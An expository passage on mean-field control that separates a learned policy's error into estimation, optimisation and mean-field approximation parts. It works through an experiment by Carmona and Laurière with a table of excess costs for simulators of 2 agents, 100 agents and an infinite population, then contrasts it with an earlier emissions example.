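- **Estimation error** comes from limited or distorted data, such as too few simulations or simulations that stop early.
- **Optimisation error** comes from ending training too soon or getting stuck at a poor policy.

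An experiment by Carmona and Laurière lets us estimate all three. Each agent's state is a number, and the policy has two parameters, K and L. K determines how strongly an agent corrects its distance from the population mean, and L determines how strongly all agents correct the mean itself. Carmona and Laurière ran the training 20 times, with 800 updates per run, each based on 1,000 randomly changed policies. They used simulators with 2 to 100 agents and one for the infinite population.

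| Simulator | Excess cost in the mean-field problem |
|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.217% |
| 100 agents | 0.0595% |
| Infinite population | 0.0623% |

These figures are averages over the last 200 updates. The infinite-population simulator was slightly worse than the 100-agent one, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

The mean-field error of the policy is zero here, at least among policies of this form. The average cost with N agents is

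(1 − 1/N) × (cost that depends on K) + (1 + 1/N) × (cost that depends on L)

When N is at least 2, both weights are positive, so the K and L that are best for the infinite population are also best for N agents. The excess costs in the table therefore come entirely from learning.

Carmona and Laurière do not divide the rest between estimation and optimisation error, but one can estimate the split from their parameters. With exact gradients and the same number of updates, the average excess cost in the mean-field problem would be about 0.0003%, roughly 200 times smaller than the 0.0623% with the infinite-population simulator. Estimation error is therefore the larger part, most likely because the sampled gradients are noisy. It is also the larger part with two agents, where exact gradients would leave an excess of about 0.02% because K learns more slowly.

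By the same formula, the optimal policy's cost is about 0.45% higher with 100 agents than the infinite-population model predicts. This error is several times larger than the loss from learning, but it does not change which policy is best.

In this experiment, more simulations would improve the result, but more agents would barely help. In the earlier emissions example, the error comes mostly from the mean-field approximation. Under the exact MFC policy, a finite team's cost is about 0.40 higher than predicted because the penalty jumps at the cap, and no amount of training on the mean-field model removes that difference. One can tell the two cases apart by testing the learned policy with the real number of agents, then retraining it with more simulations and more updates, increasing one at a time.
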